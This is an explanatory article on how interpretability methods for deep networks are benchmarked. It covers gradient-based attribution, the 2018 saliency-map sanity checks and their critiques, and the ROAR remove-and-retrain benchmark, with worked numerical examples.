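# Benchmarks for interpretability methods in deep networks: how they work and what they can show

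## What interpretability methods claim and how a claim can be tested

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. The field exists because nobody programs a network line by line. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts a very large number of weights (the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output) until the outputs are good enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

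Researchers have built many methods to fill that gap, and a second body of work tests those methods. A benchmark for an interpretability method is a scored task on which good methods should do better than bad ones. Benchmarks are hard to design because, for an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct explanation to compare a method's output with.

### Three kinds of claim

Some explanations concern the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines feature attribution as a procedure that takes a model and an input with *d* parts and returns *d* scores, one for each part's contribution to the prediction. For an image, the parts are pixels, and the scores make a heat map, or saliency map. The paper describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An attribution claim about that model might be that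 the snow pixels in a particular photograph mattered more to the answer "wolf" than the animal's pixels did.

Other explanations are claims that a direction in a network's activations encodes a concept. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. Suppose a layer has only two units, and a researcher proposes the direction (0.6, 0.8) for "blue". A sentence about the sky gives the activations (3, 4), so its value along this direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A sentence about tax gives (4, −3), and its value is 0. The first unit alone would be a poor guide to the concept, since its activation is higher for the tax sentence. In real networks, single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions and use featurizers, which map the raw activations to coordinates in which single concepts should be easier to isolate.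 According to Barez and colleagues, the value of such a feature should track the concept, and changing that value should change what the model does.

In a circuit claim, a researcher proposes that a subset of a network's components and connections, called a circuit, works together to carry out a given behaviour. The standard small example comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models, which use components called attention heads to move information between positions in a text. Given the sequence A B C A B, many transformers predict C. In the explanation that Barez and colleagues recount, a two-layer model with only attention heads needs two kinds of head to do this. The first kind writes information about each token (a word or piece of a word) into the next position, so the position of C carries a trace of the B before it. At the later B, the second kind finds the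 position with that trace and copies C forward as the prediction.

### Scoring the inputs

Most of the attribution methods that benchmarks test start from the gradient, and a model with two inputs is enough to see how they differ. Let *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, and take the input (1, 10), so that the output is 8. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each input, of the output score *S*:

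$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}=(3,\;0.5).$$

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its input:

$$x\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}=(3\times 1,\;0.5\times 10)=(3,\;5).$$

The gradient is six times as large for *x*₁ as for *x*₂, so a small change to *x*₁ moves the output six times as far as the same change to *x*₂. Gradient times input is larger for *x*₂, which contributes five of the output's eight units. Both results are correct, because "important" can mean either how strongly an input affects the output when it changes or how much it contributes to the output.

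A deep network is not linear, but near any given input it is approximately a linear function whose coefficients are given by the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used this approximation to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. Each pixel's value in the map is the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training.

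Local slopes can miss much of an input's effect, though. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU is a common network operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although *x* is the only input and must have caused the whole increase.

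Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, measures the slope along the whole route from a baseline *x*′ that stands for "nothing there" (for images, often a black picture) to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

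The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. For the two-input model, a baseline of (0, 0) gives the scores (3, 5), the same as gradient times input. A baseline of (0, 10) gives (3, 0), because *x*₂ has the same value in the baseline and the input.

Formulas for three further methods appear in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). (Their worked linear case for Integrated Gradients has a stray factor of one half, which would break completeness.) Guided Backpropagation changes what happens at each ReLU on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets the returning signal *R* through wherever the unit's forward output *f* was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the returning signal itself to be positive:

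$$R^{l}=\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;R^{l+1}.$$

The resulting pictures are cleaner, but Wang and colleagues point out that the method cannot show which parts of the image counted against the answer.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where the activations form a stack of coarse grids *A*¹, *A*², and so on, each the response of one learned filter across the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over the *Z* cells of that grid, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

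$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

SmoothGrad is a wrapper for any of these. It adds random noise to the input *N* times, computes the map *E* each time and averages:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}E(x+g_n),\qquad g_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

When *E* is the plain gradient, SmoothGrad leaves a linear model's scores unchanged, because the slopes are the same everywhere.

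### Reading and changing activations

Claims about a network's interior require other tools. The simplest is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses it.

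A probe needs labels, so it can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second, small network that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of units, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero ones. It is trained to rebuild the vector accurately while keeping few units active. Barez and colleagues report lists 2 to 16 times as long as the original vector and, for one common variant, a limit of 32 to 150 active units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept. People or other language models then name each unit by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

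A description of what a neuron does can fit all the available data and still be wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation system whose training texts contain only male doctors and no other men. One of its neurons pushes the Spanish output towards the masculine article. "Doctor" and "male" describe that neuron equally well, but only the first implies that the system chooses gender by profession. A sentence about a woman doctor or a male nurse would distinguish the two descriptions, while more text like the training data would not.

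Activation patching changes a network's activations instead of only reading them. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, saves an activation from one run, inserts it at the same point in the other and lets that run continue. In the earlier example, the second input (the counterfactual input) could be A B D A B. If a particular head carries the copied token, inserting its output from this run into the run on A B C A B should shift the prediction from C towards D. To test a whole circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with activations from a counterfactual run and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, so even a good circuit is usually incomplete.

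### No answer key

The central difficulty is that "there is no ground truth", as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) write in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They add that if anyone knew which inputs were important to the model, there would be no need to estimate their importance. Wang and colleagues note that an attribution has *d* unknown scores but only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many sets of scores add up correctly.

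Sundararajan and colleagues could not devise an empirical test that showed whether a bad result came from the attribution method, from a model that behaved oddly, or from the damage the test did to the data. They instead listed axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have, and looked for methods that satisfy them. One axiom requires a method to give identical scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if the networks are built differently.

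The axioms rule out some methods but don't determine a single right answer. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives *x*₁ all the credit for the rise from 0 to 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. They prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its family that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the family of methods and the path in advance.

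Many early evaluations relied on people's judgment. But people judge whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it seems reasonable to them, while an evaluation needs to establish whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computed. Barez and colleagues take this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg. For the wolf classifier, a heat map that highlighted the wolf's face would look convincing but be wrong, while the correct map, which highlights the snow, would look like a fault in the method. Evaluations that measure how much of a heat map falls inside a human-drawn box around the object have the same weakness. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, and comparing the map with the box cannot show whether the network used the leaf.

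Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without access to any model. Some of the pictures were strikingly similar. Edges tend to fall on the object, so these pictures match what viewers expect to see.

### Four ways round the problem

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim is useful only if some test could in principle prove it wrong. When researchers have no correct explanation to check against, they can run such a test in four main ways: they can compare the method with a control, remove what the method marks as important, plant a known answer, or intervene inside the model.

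A control is a baseline that uses no information about the model. For saliency maps, it can be a random ranking of pixels or an edge detector, and applying the same method to an untrained network is also a useful comparison. For probes, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks with randomly assigned labels. If a probe reaches 97 per cent accuracy on parts of speech but 90 per cent on random labels, most of its success reflects what the probe can memorise, and only the seven-point difference is evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Controls are easy to run and good at catching useless methods, but beating one is only weak evidence that a method is accurate, since a method can be better than chance and still be mostly wrong.

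Removal tests assume that a prediction should get worse when the parts of the input that mattered to it are removed. A typical test scrambles the pixels scored as most important and measures how far the class score falls. But the score may fall only because an image with scrambled patches is unlike anything in the training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR, addresses this by retraining the network on the altered images, so the network being tested is no longer quite the one whose behaviour was in question.

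Planting an answer means creating a case in which the experimenter knows the truth because they put it there. Hooker and colleagues did this with artificial data of 16 inputs, only 4 of which carry any trace of the hidden quantity that decides the label. A good ranking of the inputs should put those four at the top. However, all 16 inputs also share a noise term, so a linear model can use the other twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it. Those twelve can therefore matter to the model even though they reveal nothing about the label by themselves. Planting evidence in the data determines what there is to learn, but the experimenter still has to check what the network learned. Writing the answer directly into the network's weights removes the need for that check, but a hand-built network may be easier to explain than a trained one, or simply different.

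Interventions such as activation patching can test claims about a model's internals. A claim that some direction encodes "blue", or that two heads copy a token, implies a prediction about what will happen when someone changes only that direction or those heads. RAVEL, a benchmark for language models, scores methods on predictions of this kind. In work on model internals, passing such tests has become close to the definition of faithfulness. Lee and colleagues describe a faithful method as one whose features have a causal link to the model's behaviour, verified by interventions. This evidence is stronger than a probe's, but it is easy to over-read. If erasing a piece of information changes nothing, the network may still use that information, because a second copy elsewhere can take over. If the behaviour does change, other structures may also be able to control it. Barez and colleagues give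 the example of refusal in language models, where a single direction can steer a model towards or away from declining a request, but the same network may contain unidentified structures that can do the same.

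## Randomising the model: the 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps

An untrained network is an easy control to use when testing a saliency method. It has the same architecture as the trained network, but its weights are random. If a method produces much the same heat map for both networks, the map cannot be showing anything the trained network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. One randomises the network's weights, and the other randomises the labels in its training data.

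### Scrambling the weights

In the model parameter randomisation test, the experimenter computes a saliency map for a trained network, replaces learned weights with random ones, computes the map again for the same image and compares the two. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so new weights always give a different gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues randomised deep networks in two ways. In the cascading version, they started at the output layer and worked down, randomising one more layer or block at each step until no learned weights remained. In the independent version, they randomised each layer separately, keeping the others as trained, to see which layers a map depended on.

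"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of everyday photographs, and randomised it in 17 steps. The paper also used small networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measures the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by importance and measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. One uses the original scores and the other uses their absolute values, so that strong evidence against a class counts as much as strong evidence for it. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth correlates histograms of gradients (HOGs), which summarise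 the directions in which brightness changes across a map, so it mostly picks up outlines. As a baseline for unrelated maps, the paper compares gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise, and all four measures are within 0.002 of zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's coarser one. Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in either method's maps on any architecture or dataset, however many layers they randomised. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps whether the weights were trained or completely random, so a radiologist could have learned nothing about the trained network from its map.

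Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised, and the Spearman correlation between the absolute values of the original and new scores stayed high. But randomising the weights scrambled the signs of the scores, and the correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

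### Shuffling the labels

For the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8. They then trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. A deep network can do this by memorising the images. On new images, its accuracy was no better than guessing. The researchers then drew saliency maps of the same test images for this network and for one trained on the true labels.

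The results largely matched those of the first test. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, many signs changed but the digit's shape stayed clear. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

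### Why the outlines survive

Gradient times input keeps the outline because the image itself is one of the two things it multiplies. Take a strip of five pixels, (0, 0, 9, 8, 0), with a bright stroke on a black background, and two random gradients:

$$u=(0.5,\,-0.7,\,0.4,\,-0.6,\,0.1),\qquad v=(-0.2,\,0.9,\,-0.5,\,0.7,\,0.3).$$

The products are (0, 0, 3.6, −4.8, 0) and (0, 0, −4.5, 5.6, 0). The absolute values of the two maps rank the pixels identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the correlation is −1, and it would average zero over many random draws. Adebayo and colleagues ran the same experiment on whole images and found that the input's structure dominates the product. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same property because it multiplies an average gradient by each pixel's distance from black.

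Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the image, so its outlines need another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues looked for one in a very small convolutional network, which slides a single random filter across the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. In one dimension, suppose the filter is (1, −2, 0.5) and the image is a row of pixels with brightness … 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 …. Where the brightness is constant, the filter's output is −0.5 times the brightness, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the gradient is zero too. The output is positive only where the filter is centred on the last 1, where it is 1 − 2 + 2.5 = 1.5. The three pixels around the jump therefore get gradients of 1, −2 and 0.5, and every other pixel gets zero. If the filter's weights add up to a positive number instead, all pixels well away from the jump have the same gradient, and any pixel with a different gradient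 lies near the jump.

This network has learned nothing, yet its saliency map highlights the edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in stacks of convolutional layers, though they don't prove it. They also cite a theoretical analysis in which Nie, Zhang and Patel found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. When Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency methods with an edge detector, Guided Backpropagation and its variants matched it most closely. These methods also responded least to the randomisation tests.

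### What the tests can rule out

To reject a method, the experimenter first finds a change to the model or the data that leaves the method's output the same, then asks whether the intended task requires the output to respond to that change. If it does, the method is unsuitable for the task. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses. The rejection applies only to tasks that require the output to respond to the change, and Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map which depends only on the architecture could still be useful to someone studying the architecture.

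Passing is much weaker evidence. A "method" that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and returned noise would pass both tests, because its map would change completely with any new set of weights, but it would be useless. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly treats the weight test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Deciding what counts as a pass also takes judgment. The book counts SmoothGrad as passing, even though its map turns into something like the output of a noisy edge detector, rather than plain noise, as the weights become random.

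Within a year, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) introduced a method designed to pass the tests. Gupta and Arora noticed that gradient-times-input maps for different labels share many pixels. For a handwritten 3, the map for "7" also shows a 3. Their method keeps a pixel with a positive score only if the chosen label gives it a higher score than any other label does, and a pixel with a negative score only if the chosen label gives it the lowest. It sets all other pixels to zero. For example, it removes a pixel that scores 3 for the chosen label and 5 for another.

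Gupta and Arora's maps went almost blank when they randomised any single layer of an ImageNet network, while the ordinary maps kept the shape of the bird. The competition rule itself produces this result. When the gradients are random, each of the *k* labels is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so the chosen label rarely wins. (They put its chance at 1/*k*. Counting the lowest negative scores as well roughly doubles that, which for ImageNet's 1,000 classes still leaves only about one pixel in 500.)

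In a trained network, more of the map survives. Gupta and Arora observe that the predicted label's score is often two to four times as high as the others', which ties its gradient more closely to the image. Each label's high scores are also concentrated in a minority of pixels. If these make up 20 per cent of the image, two labels compete for only about 4 per cent of it. These are reasons to expect a usable map, but they don't show that the surviving pixels are the ones the network relied on. Gupta and Arora describe the new maps as comparable in quality to gradient times input, and they call for tests that disrupt the network less.

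### Signs and noise

The argument over signs began before the full paper appeared. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier paper by Adebayo, Gilmer, Goodfellow and Kim, reported that random and learned weights gave visually and quantitatively similar explanations. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the similarity to two choices in the analysis, which were ignoring signs and, for Integrated Gradients, counting pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. With a black baseline, every pixel in the black background of a digit scores zero whatever the weights are, which raises the similarity.

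Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients wrote the reply, but the signed correlations in the full paper support its first point. This helps users who separate positive from negative scores, because they will see different maps before and after randomisation. Users who look at absolute values will see the same bird in both.

SSIM raises another problem, because it favours noisy maps. For matching patches *A* and *B* from two maps, SSIM is the product of two fractions. The first compares the patches' average values, and the second compares their patterns:

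$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

where *c* is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this second fraction almost vanishes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that, for given patch means and non-negative covariance, no map can expect a lower SSIM than one with zero covariance. A low SSIM is a good score in this test, so pure noise gets the best score available. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage that has nothing to do with accuracy.

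The original results show signs of the same problem. Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 were about as stable, measured by SSIM, as those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, but Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed and the other two failed. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so they have little pixel noise to lower their SSIM.

### The choice of task

A saliency map might also stay the same after randomisation because the correct map happens to be the same for the trained and randomised networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so random convolutional layers respond to the digit, and a trained network should use it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the test, and that ImageNet's centred, single objects may have a similar effect.

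Their remedy averages over several tasks *t* on which the image *x* could plausibly appear. Writing *E*(*x*; *M*) for the saliency map of model *M*, they define the effect of training as

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big[E(x;M_t)-E(x;M')\big]\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x),$$

where *M<sub>t</sub>* is a network trained on task *t* and *M*′ is a random one. The original test uses only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones, on which a trained network should look somewhere different from a random network.

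For one of these tasks, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On an intact digit, Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and a random one. For another task, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the picture from the first group of classes. The map for a network trained to about 77 per cent accuracy highlighted the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the modified test gave no reason to prefer either.

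Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps, not similarity scores, and they tested only these two methods. Their examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is always independent of the model, but they are less reassuring for someone debugging an ordinary classifier, such as the X-ray network, where the map did stay the same. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug with a method that is independent of the model. They argue that a carefully run test may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between the methods in use.

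Binder and colleagues also cite work by Kokhlikyan and others, who found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that locate objects in a picture and reports that explanations of one of them, EfficientDet-D0, pass.

### What random layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues started from conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation, which does badly when the model is randomised but well on removal tests. In their removal test, they replaced the 30 patches that a map scored highest with blurred copies, one at a time, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, confidence fell faster with maps from Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) than with maps from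 the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

This removal test can't establish which maps are correct either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurred patches make an image partly implausible, and several of them helped to invent LRP. But the disagreement still needs explaining, and SSIM's bias towards noise explains only part of it. They argue that randomising from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour, so an accurate map should stay partly the same.

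If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above get no information about it, whether their weights are learned or random, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence when the layers above are randomised. Binder and colleagues compare a group of strongly active units with a group of weakly active ones, all feeding the same randomly weighted unit. If the groups are equally large and the strong activations are at least ten times the weak ones, then by their formula the weak group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more than the strong group. The parts of the image that strongly activated the lower layers therefore usually still dominate the output.

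Architectures with skip connections, such as ResNets, preserve even more, because these connections carry activations past each block of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals. A completely new saliency map would therefore have been inaccurate for this slightly changed network.

These arguments work best for the early steps of the cascade. Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in Guided Backpropagation's maps even after the last step, when no learned layer remains. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they object to ranking methods by how much it changes. They would use the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect.

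### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test so that its scores could be compared. They first checked whether the order of randomisation mattered. Randomising a single layer, whether they started from the top or the bottom, reduced the ImageNet networks' accuracy to chance, about 0.1 per cent. Yet every saliency method scored better when they started from the bottom, including Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected when they started from the top.

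Their first revision, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), reduces the effect of noise by averaging each network's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It also starts the randomisation from the bottom layer. As expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, gradient methods scored worse once averaging had removed their noise, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other, so most of the difference between methods remained.

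The second revision, Efficient MPRT, no longer compares the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and asks whether the map becomes more complex when the whole network is random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i .$$

Here *e* is the map for the trained network and *ê* the map for the random one. To compute the complexity *ξ*, Hedström and colleagues sort the pixel scores into *B* = 100 bins by value, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share that falls in bin *i*. They reason that a random network's output is more uncertain, so an accurate explanation of it should look more disordered. If complexity rises from 2 to 3, the method scores 0.5.

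By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method came first across all the networks and datasets. Hedström and colleagues also included random scores as a control, much as ROAR had included random rankings. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked below this control by small margins.

The new measure is also flawed, because its bins count how many pixels have each score but not where those pixels are. If randomisation moved every highlight to a different part of the image but kept the same mix of values, the method would score zero even though the map had changed completely. Noisy methods have a related disadvantage, since a map that is already disordered for the trained network has less room to become more disordered. The reversal in Guided Backpropagation's favour may therefore reflect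 a different bias more than a better measurement.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable these tests are. They made small changes to images or weights, which should barely affect a test's results, and disruptive changes, which should affect them a lot. They then combined the outcomes into a reliability score from 0 to 1. The original test did not score highest in any of 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods. But its average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, compared with 0.53 to 0.74 for the two revisions, and many of the differences were within the spread between repeated runs.

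The maps from all ten saliency methods changed at least somewhat when Hedström and colleagues randomised the network. Binder and colleagues recommend reading the test as a yes-or-no check. Read that way, all ten methods pass, including Guided Backpropagation, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

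## Removing pixels and retraining: the 2019 ROAR benchmark

A randomisation test can show that a saliency map depends on the network, but it can't rank two maps that both do. Removal tests rank maps by how much the network's performance drops when an experimenter removes each map's top-scoring pixels, and the best map is the one that causes the largest drop. Because an image has no blank state, the experimenter has to overwrite those pixels with other values, and the network then responds to the new values as well as to the loss of the original ones.

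### Deleting pixels from a fixed network

The standard deletion test comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), by Samek, Binder and colleagues. The experimenter sorts the pixels or small patches of an image by their scores and overwrites them one step at a time, starting with the highest. After each step *k*, the experimenter records *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾), the probability that the network still gives to its original answer. The score after *L* steps is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

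$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and the two patches at the top of one map lower it to 0.5 and then to 0.3. The map's score is (0.4 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.33. If another map lists the same patches in the opposite order and the probability goes to 0.8 and then 0.3, its score is only 0.23.

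In this test, LRP beat gradient maps on all three photograph collections that Samek and colleagues used. On one of them, the gradient maps did worse than a random order of patches. The team, which included inventors of LRP, acknowledged that the test moves images away from the kind the network was trained on. This matters more for gradient maps, because a gradient describes how the network's output changes near the original image.

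An experimenter can also delete the lowest-scored pixels first. If the map is good, the network's answer should then stay the same for as long as possible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that the two deletion orders can produce rankings of methods that disagree almost completely, although the rankings should match. The team tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and deleted up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels.

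When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the highest-scored pixels first, the best method depended on the replacement colour. Gradient times input ranked first with the dataset's average colour, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, ranked first with random colours. When they replaced the lowest-scored pixels first, gradient times input ranked last and the edge detector was among the best, even though it has no access to the network. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over such an area with the average colour removes little that identifies the object.

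The signs of the scores caused a problem here too, because SHAP and gradient times input give negative scores to pixels that count against the answer. The "lowest first" order therefore starts with the most negative pixels, not those with scores near zero. Both methods did worse than random in this order, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less.

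Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the test ranks the methods in the same way from one image to the next. They treated each image as a judge and computed Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between judges:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here *D<sub>o</sub>* is the disagreement between the rankings and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods. An average over 10,000 images can therefore look very precise even when it is a poor guide to which map to trust for the next image.

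Another metric correlates each pixel's score with the effect of deleting that pixel alone. For individual images, its correlation with AOPC ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 depending on the saliency method, so the two probably don't measure the same thing. All these results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that deletion scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

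Even a perfectly repeatable deletion score could be measuring distribution shift. Hooker and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by overwriting a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of the clean images correctly, but only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones. They then trained new networks from scratch on images damaged in the same way, which reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it because the images were so unlike its training data.

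### Retraining on the damaged images

The benchmark that Hooker and colleagues built on this observation is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and use the saliency method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, overwrite the highest-scored fraction *t* of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
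3. Train a new network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the overwritten training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the overwritten test images.
5. Repeat for *t* = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, with five networks each time.

A method scores better when the final accuracy is lower. Because the new network is trained from the start on images containing the average-coloured pixels, it can learn to ignore them.

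Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on their artificial data with 16 inputs, which they generated from the formula

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=(z>0).$$

Here *z* is the hidden quantity that decides the label, *a* is nonzero only for the four informative inputs, and *dη* is the shared noise, which is much larger than the other terms. The researchers then tested the worst ranking they could think of, which put the twelve uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted those twelve, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had deleted all twelve (75 per cent of the inputs) and started on the informative four.

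As noted earlier, though, a linear model can use those twelve inputs to cancel the shared noise. A version with three inputs shows how this affects the two tests. Let

$$x_1=0.2z+\eta,\qquad x_2=0.1z+\eta,\qquad x_3=\eta,$$

and add a very small amount of independent noise to each. The best linear model computes *x*₁ − *x*₃, which is 0.2*z*, and is almost always right. If the experimenter sets *x*₃ to its average of zero, the same model computes 0.2*z* + *η* and gets the label right only about 56 per cent of the time. A retrained model can switch to *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is 0.1*z*, and recover nearly all the lost accuracy.

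The deletion test correctly shows that *x*₃ mattered to the original model, while ROAR correctly shows that *x*₃ is dispensable in the data. Someone who wants to know why a particular model gave a particular answer is asking about the original model.

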